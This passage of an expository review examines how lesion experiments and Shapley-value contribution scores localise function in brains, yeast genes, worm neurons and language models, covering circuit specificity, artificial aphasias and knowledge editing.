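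The predictor was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Toba and colleagues estimated the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders and repeated this on 1,000 resampled sets of patients. They then grouped the elements with the smallest contributions with the rest of the brain and repeated the analysis, until they had the smallest set of elements for which the rest of the brain made no significant contribution.

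Three elements remained, all on the right side of the brain, which controls the left side of the body:

- the corticospinal tract, which carries commands from the cortex to the spinal cord
- the internal capsule, a dense band of fibres deep in the hemisphere
- a tract that links the cortex to the cerebellum

A neurologist would expect the first two, the corticospinal tract and the internal capsule, but they are not really separate parts, because the tract runs through the capsule. Damage to the two was strongly correlated. Toba and colleagues admit that correlated damage might also explain the result for the tract to the cerebellum, whose role in weakness is less well established.

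The motor cortex, where many of these commands start, is missing from the list. Patients with damage there may have recovered by the time they were examined. Another possible reason is that only ten patients had lesions in the part of the brain that includes it. The stroke scale also doesn't test fine finger movements, which often remain impaired.

A study of 394 patients soon after their strokes (Malherbe and colleagues, 2021) did find a contribution from the paracentral lobule, which includes the motor cortex for the leg. Recovery could explain the difference between the two studies, but they also divided the brain differently. Meier and Hillis, in *Evolution of lesion-behavior relationships over time*, argue that deficits soon after a stroke probably reveal which parts of the network were critical before the damage. Six months later, a region may look unimportant because the patient has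 learned to do without it.

The random forest classified 95 per cent of the 272 patients correctly, compared with 80 per cent for shuffled scores. Because 242 of the patients had no weakness on the left, a program that always predicted "no weakness" would have been right 89 per cent of the time. The random forest made about 14 errors where that program would have made 30, an improvement of about 6 percentage points, compared with 15 over shuffled scores.

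Toba and colleagues also trained their predictor on the exact percentage of damage and then applied it to elements that were either intact or destroyed, a mismatch that Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues had advised against. In a random order, about half of the elements are missing on average, but presumably none of the 272 patients had lost half of their brain. Toba and colleagues warn that correlated damage can bias the predictors on which MSA depends. The method recovered the best-known pathway for movement from 150 candidates, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that it would work as well for a function whose anatomy nobody knows.

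### Knocking out genes

Genes suit these methods better than brain regions do, because biologists can delete a chosen gene completely and test whole colonies of nearly identical cells. But deleting a single gene often has little visible effect, because the cell may have a duplicate of the gene or another way to do the same job.

Kaufman and colleagues measured how well yeast survived ultraviolet light, which damages DNA and can stall the machinery that copies it. The five genes they studied help the cell continue copying past the damage. REV3 codes for part of a specialized copying enzyme, and RAD18 helps modify a ring-shaped clamp that holds such enzymes on the DNA. The other three, RAD24, ELG1 and CTF18, code for parts of complexes that probably load clamps onto the DNA.

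Their shortened formula for DNA repair, which leaves out CTF18, makes it possible to compare single knockouts with Shapley values:

| Gene | Loss from knocking out this gene alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| RAD18 | 100% | 42.5% |
| REV3 | 61% | 24.7% |
| RAD24 | 47% | 18.5% |
| ELG1 | 37% | 14.3% |

The genes rank in the same order in both columns. According to the formula, single knockouts would have been enough to find all four, because the genes support one another and none is a backup for another. The multiple knockouts were useful because they showed what each gene can do when others are missing.

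Without REV3, for example, the formula still predicts 39 per cent of normal performance, all of which depends on RAD24 and ELG1. If these two genes only helped to load the enzyme that REV3 provides, they would be useless without it. Kaufman and colleagues concluded that there is probably at least one other copying enzyme, and suggested the one encoded by RAD30. REV3 and RAD18 provide 26 per cent of normal performance without any of the three loading genes, so either the cell has other loaders or the enzyme can do some of its work without a loader.

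These hypotheses rest partly on predicted scores, but biologists can test them directly by deleting RAD30 as well and measuring survival again. Researchers can't cause a stroke in a person to test a hypothesis about the brain.

The experiments on worms are somewhere in between. A laser can destroy chosen pairs of neurons, but the tests covered only an eighth of the configurations. The MSA results matched the conclusion of the biologists who did the experiments that the pair ASE matters most for finding all four chemicals. The biologists also thought the worm processed chlorine in much the same way as two of the other chemicals, but the contributions MSA calculated for chlorine were quite different. Contributions were spread more evenly over the neurons for serotonin than for any other chemical.

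Biologists can now use gene-editing tools such as CRISPR to disable several chosen genes in the same cell, but the number of combinations is still a problem. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs. In a system of 100 genes, even a complete set of single and double knockouts would cover only 2 per cent of what a Shapley value averages over. It would also miss any function that three genes can each perform alone, because disabling two of them would leave the third working.

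## Does a high contribution score show where a function resides?

A function can depend on a part without residing in it. A phone's calculator stops working when the battery is dead, but the battery doesn't do the arithmetic, and everything else on the phone stops working too. To show that a part is specific to one function, a researcher also has to measure other functions and find that losing the part harms them much less.

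### Circuits that serve every task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures specificity in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks include addition, multiple-choice science questions and the task with two names. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, the researchers used gradients to list the highest-scoring 10 per cent of the model's elements. A task's circuit is the set of elements that appear in at least half of its lists. The researchers then set the elements of each circuit to zero and measured the model's accuracy on every task.

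They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the elements, and once with individual MLP neurons. Where the table has two figures, each comes from a different way of calculating the gradient scores.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Elements per model | 234 to 1,188 | 229,376 to 350,208 |
| Share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% or 78.4% | 3.9% or 4.5% |
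| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 or 5.4 points | 29.4 or 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks would pass an ordinary lesion test, since for most tasks removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size and composition. But removing a different task's circuit did nearly as much damage, because the circuits overlap heavily. In one Llama model, all six circuits share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks. These blocks probably do general work that every task needs, like the phone's battery. Addition was an exception, because the model lost 95 per cent of its accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks when the components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's were removed.

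Circuits of neurons are much more specific, but they contain only about 4% of the neurons that score highest on any given example. Some of this inconsistency may be due to noise in the gradient scores. The two scoring methods produced component circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical, which is less than the 0.56 overlap between one method's circuits for different tasks.

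Consistency also seems to be separate from importance. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ablating the 1 per cent of units most associated with a grammatical phenomenon lowered performance by 7.6 per cent on average, compared with 1.7 per cent for random units. Losses were not significantly larger for the phenomena with the most consistent units.

### Neurons that specialise

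Larger models provide better evidence of specialisation. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. Each problem had a nearly identical twin with a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they used attribution patching to find the 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons that contributed most to the difference between the twins' answers. They then gave the model a problem from a different task and replaced these neurons' activity with their activity on that problem's twin.

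| Task that supplied the neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks of the same kind | Accuracy lost on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Reasoning about the physical world | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| Average over all pairs of tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

The average of 25.9 per cent slightly overstates the effect. Twenty of the 46 tasks involve formal reasoning, so two thirds of the same-kind pairs come from the domain with the largest effect. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19 per cent, which is still far above the loss on other kinds of task.

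The type of lesion could also have exaggerated the specificity, but Han and colleagues got similar results when they set the neurons to zero instead of giving them the twin's activity. A neuron that tracks whether a noun is plural should respond the same way to 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so giving it the twin's activity would change nothing, even if the model needs its normal activity, whereas setting it to zero would disturb it. The way they chose the neurons remains a limitation, because comparing twins can't reveal neurons that the model uses in the same way for every arithmetic problem.

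The top neurons overlapped by 12.9 per cent between tasks of the same kind and by 3.0 per cent between tasks of different kinds. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05 per cent, so even tasks of different kinds share far more neurons than chance would produce. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else. This suggests the finer divisions in the larger models reflect more than differences in vocabulary, although GPT-2 also differs from them in many other ways.

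One can list where these neurons are, but they don't form a distinct region like Broca's area in the frontal lobe. Neurons for all four kinds of task sit mostly side by side in the same middle and late layers.

### Does a language model have a language area?

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing its activity when a person reads sentences with its activity when they read lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same kind of material and selected the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to sentences relative to made-up words. In ten models, ablating these units severely damaged performance on language tests, while ablating random units had little effect. Even ablating 0.125 per cent caused a notable drop. An intact Mistral-7B continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the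 lazy dog", but after ablation it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

These units responded selectively, since they were also more active for ordinary language than for equations or computer code, but the effects of lesioning them were not limited to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand a question, and so fails every task given to it in words. People with damage only to their language areas, however, can often still calculate and reason. The same method found units for demanding reasoning in only three of ten models, and units for reasoning about other people's beliefs in four.

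Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suspect that the lesions damaged the models more generally. A few neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and storing these values imprecisely can be enough to ruin a model. A method that looks for large differences in activity may therefore select these neurons whatever their function.

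This objection may be weaker than it sounds, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-statistic. This divides the difference in activity by a measure of its variability, so a unit would not rank higher just because all its values were 20 times larger. Some of these neurons could still be among the selected units, and random units are a poor control for that. Units with equally large activations would be a better control.

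*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds a different control, the units that were least active during the task. Ablating these sometimes did more harm than ablating the most active ones. Ablating units picked out by the mathematical contrast often impaired social reasoning more than ablating the "social" units did. As with the auditory cortex, a unit's activity during a task did not reliably show whether the task depended on that unit.

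Lesions of language neurons spared reasoning in Han and colleagues' experiment and destroyed it in this one, probably because the two experiments selected different kinds of neurons. Han and colleagues used the contrast between "the key is" and "the keys are", which identifies neurons that track grammatical number. A model that loses track of grammatical number can still add 86 and 15. This experiment used the contrast between sentences and made-up words, which can identify whatever the model needs in order to read.

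### Comparing patterns of impairment

Neurologists rarely rely on a single score, and also look at which errors a patient makes. Among people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, those with Broca's aphasia typically speak in halting, ungrammatical fragments, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If lesions in different parts of a model produced different patterns of error, researchers would learn more about what those parts do than from a general drop in performance.

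Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, tested this on five models with about a billion parameters each. They zeroed between 25 and 100 per cent of the weights in one attention or MLP weight matrix, in one layer at a time. The damaged models answered 20 prompts, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the 112,426 outputs for symptoms of aphasia.

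At least one symptom appeared in 59.4 per cent of outputs after MLP lesions and 56.8 per cent after attention lesions. MLP lesions more often produced vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention lesions more often caused problems with fluency and word forms. The difference between these patterns was reliable but small, at 3.7 percentage points across all symptoms combined. It rose to 8.1 points when a lesion removed a whole matrix.

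The symptoms also depended on the depth of the lesion. Grammatical symptoms were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and fluency problems peaked with damage about 60 per cent of the way through the model. Damage to the last 30 per cent of the layers had almost no effect on the symptoms.

Roll and colleagues also compared the models with 6,000 samples of human language, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia:

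| Symptom | Human samples | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Failure to find words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Straying off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Some of the repetition occurred because the test had the models always choose the most probable next token. Even so, the models' symptoms did not combine as the patients' did. In a smaller set of texts that specialists had checked, 50 of 306 human samples matched one of the classic types of aphasia, compared with none of 255 from models. A lesion that shortens a model's sentences therefore does not show that the damaged matrix is the model's Broca's area. Lesions of a single layer also had no detectable effect on a model with 7 billion parameters, so the method may have to remove much more from larger models.

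*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite approach and searches for lesions that produce a chosen target, either Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any type. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of patients telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They gave 11 models the same two tasks and removed attention heads until the classifier gave the model's answer more than a 50 per cent chance of being the target type. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases.

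Further tests count against the apparent conclusion that this locates two different language functions. Within the same model, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion, and the total number of shared heads was three times that expected by chance. When the lesioned models answered other prompts, the targeted type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers. Their language was still worse in general, and they correctly answered a median of 4 out of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions, down from 8.5.

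The researchers also restored single heads. For most heads this removed the symptoms of aphasia, but 80 per cent of the resulting answers were gibberish and only 13 per cent were normal. If each head had supplied some of the missing language function, restoring it should have brought the answers closer to normal.

The paper concludes that language functions can be isolated in discrete circuits, but the result of 1 in 184 suggests that the search found sets of heads that happened to distort one particular answer in the right way. Adding a vector to the model's activity worked better. The vector was the difference between the model's average activity on patients' transcripts and on those of healthy speakers. With the vector, the classifier found the targeted type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. The models seem to represent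 something general about each type of aphasia, but these lesions did not locate it.

### Dividing the same system into different parts

Even a perfectly measured contribution depends on how the researcher divides the system. In the device with two batteries and a lamp, the lamp has a Shapley value of 2/3. If both batteries sit in one case and the researcher can only remove the whole case, the device has two elements. Both are necessary, so each gets 1/2, and the lamp's value drops although nothing in the device has changed.

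Dividing the lamp has the opposite effect. If the researcher treats its bulb and socket as separate elements, each gets 5/12, so together they get 5/6.

| Elements | Batteries' total share | Lamp's total share |
|---|---|---|
| Battery case, lamp | 50% | 50% |
| Two batteries, lamp | 33% | 67% |
| Two batteries, bulb, socket | 17% | 83% |
| Two batteries, ten necessary pieces of lamp | 1.5% | 98.5% |

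In this device, a component's total share falls if it is split into parts that can replace each other and rises if it is split into parts that all need each other. So a claim that attention heads account for 30 per cent of a model's performance and MLP blocks for 70 per cent would mean little on its own. The figures could be quite different if the researcher divided each MLP block into its thousands of neurons.

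Some units may still be better than others. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that neurons are poor units because many respond to mixtures of unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Lesioning such a neuron could impair recognition of both. Many researchers therefore switched to features found with sparse autoencoders.

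Opinion has since moved back towards neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a model's computation takes about as few MLP neurons as features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main role, if their positive and negative activations are counted separately. In November 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

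If Cammarata is right, a neuron with one main job could still serve many different tasks, or only a few examples of one task. A neuron that responded only to numbers ending in 6, for example, would matter for some sums and not others. This could explain why neuron circuits vary so much from example to example even though they are specific to a task.

Using features instead of neurons does not seem to solve the problem either. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, feature circuits in one model, Gemma-2-2B, were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Perhaps addition is too broad a category to correspond to a fixed list of small parts.

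### Choosing the function and the score

The choice of function matters just as much. Suppose that each of the two batteries can power the lamp for five hours. A researcher could score whether the lamp lights at all, how many hours it burns, or whether it burns for a full ten hours:

| Performance score | Battery A | Battery B | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it light? | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| How many hours does it burn? | 25% | 25% | 50% |
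| Does it burn for ten hours? | 33% | 33% | 33% |

All these shares are correct Shapley values for the same device and lesions. The batteries are backups for each other if the lamp's function is to light up, but both are necessary if its function is to burn for ten hours. Asking how important battery A is "for the lamp" is therefore imprecise unless the function is specified.

Hanna and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared circuits for ten tasks in five language models. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as agreement between subject and verb, and five tested its use, such as naming the capital of a country. To see whether the two kinds of task have separate circuits, they first measured how many connections the circuits shared. The median overlap was 0.15 for pairs of form tasks, and 0.11 for pairs of use tasks and for mixed pairs. This measure showed hardly any sign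 of a common network for the form of language.

Two circuits that differ greatly in size cannot have a high overlap score. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71 per cent of the connections, while the circuit for a task about coloured objects contained 3.00 per cent. Even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one, their overlap score would be 0.24.

They then tested how well the model could do one task with only the circuit for another task working normally. Circuits for form tasks did better on other form tasks than on use tasks, and the reverse was true of circuits for use tasks. The same circuits look separate by one measure and not by the other. Both results can be right, because two sets of connections can do similar work in different places. Overlap comes closer to measuring location, while performance on the other task comes closer to measuring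 function.

A researcher can also break a broad function into narrower ones. Fakhar and Hilgetag suggest calculating separate contributions to each component of a behaviour. In Space Invaders, for example, one could measure contributions to avoiding shots separately from contributions to hitting aliens. This would reduce the problem Jonas and Kording had with their microprocessor, where starting a game involved too many different operations.

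### Localisation and editing

Early methods for editing language models relied on the idea that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. They used restoring experiments to locate a fact, then edited the MLP weights in the middle layers, where restoring seemed to have the largest effect.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that this reasoning fails. The localisation results did not indicate which MLP layer was best to edit when replacing one fact with another, and edits worked well in layers where the fact did not seem to be. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. For one of these, success was related to the localisation results, but the choice of layer predicted success far better.

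To replace a model's answer, an editor needs a place from which the new answer can reach the output, which may not be where the old answer came from. Every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so a later layer can override an earlier one. A restoring experiment measures the effect of putting the right information back, and it isn't designed to predict the effect of writing in different information.

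Contribution scores are better at predicting the effects of removal, which is what they measure. Shah and colleagues used such scores to choose 25 filters whose removal largely ended an image classifier's reliance on a blue square. But removing or editing a shared component can have side effects. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* warns that editing a weight matrix to change one fact may affect other behaviours if the matrix is used for many tasks.

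Inferring a location from a successful edit is equally risky. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a search for the best edit at a set of locations in a model. The best edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. An edit that produces the desired behaviour is therefore little evidence that the model normally produces that behaviour at the edited location.

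In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024), Ting-Yun Chang, Jesse Thomason and Robin Jia tested five localisation methods directly by planting information in a known place. They taught a model new text by changing only a small, chosen set of its weights, then checked whether the methods could find those weights. In a second test, they used text that models had memorised during ordinary training. They disabled the neurons each method picked out and measured how much of the text the model forgot.

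The two tests ranked the methods consistently, and methods adapted from pruning (removing unnecessary parts to make a network smaller) did well in both. This is encouraging because a method that found planted text well could still have failed on text the model had learned normally. But even the best methods identified neurons that were not specific to a single memorised text.

Tests with planted text have a limitation much like that of the simulated stroke deficits. The researchers know which weights they changed, but the model also needs many unchanged parts to reproduce the text. A method that identifies one of those parts is marked wrong, although a lesion there might well stop the model from reproducing the text. The test measures whether a method can find the weights that were changed to store the text, which is only one meaning of "where the function resides".

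### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

Indra Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that Shapley values are the wrong tool for explanation altogether. They were writing about a model's inputs, such as a loan applicant's income and age, but most of their objections also apply to its internal parts.

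An input's contribution score depends on what it means to remove that input. Suppose a model uses only income, and age always rises in step with income in the data. If removing income means predicting it from the remaining inputs, it can be recovered from age, so each input gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use age. If it means replacing income with a random value, age correctly gets no credit, but the model is given combinations of age and income that never occur. Lesion studies replace activity directly, so they avoid this kind of false credit but have the problem of unrealistic states.

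Kumar and colleagues also see little reason to accept the additivity axiom. Young's proof answers part of this objection because it relies on monotonicity instead. It doesn't address their complaint that an average over all coalitions often fails to answer the question people have. An applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know what to change, and can't tell from a high Shapley value for income whether earning a little more would have been enough. A surgeon wants to know what will happen if a particular region is missing from this patient's brain, not from a brain with a random half of its regions removed.

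Fakhar and Hilgetag accept that a Shapley value does not reveal a mechanism or show what computation an element performs. They treat it as a measure of how much each element contributes to the result, and so as a guide to which elements to study next. This seems reasonable, but the highest-scoring elements may not be specific to the function being studied. In a language model, the top contributors to addition may be MLP blocks that every task needs, and studying those would reveal little about addition. The scores would be a better guide if researchers calculated them for several tasks and looked for elements that matter for only one. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues' index of specialisation offers a way to do this.

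Shapley values worked as a guide in the network that plays Space Invaders. Fakhar and Hilgetag used them to identify two important connections to neuron 0. To find out why these connections mattered, they then recorded the neurons while the damaged network played.
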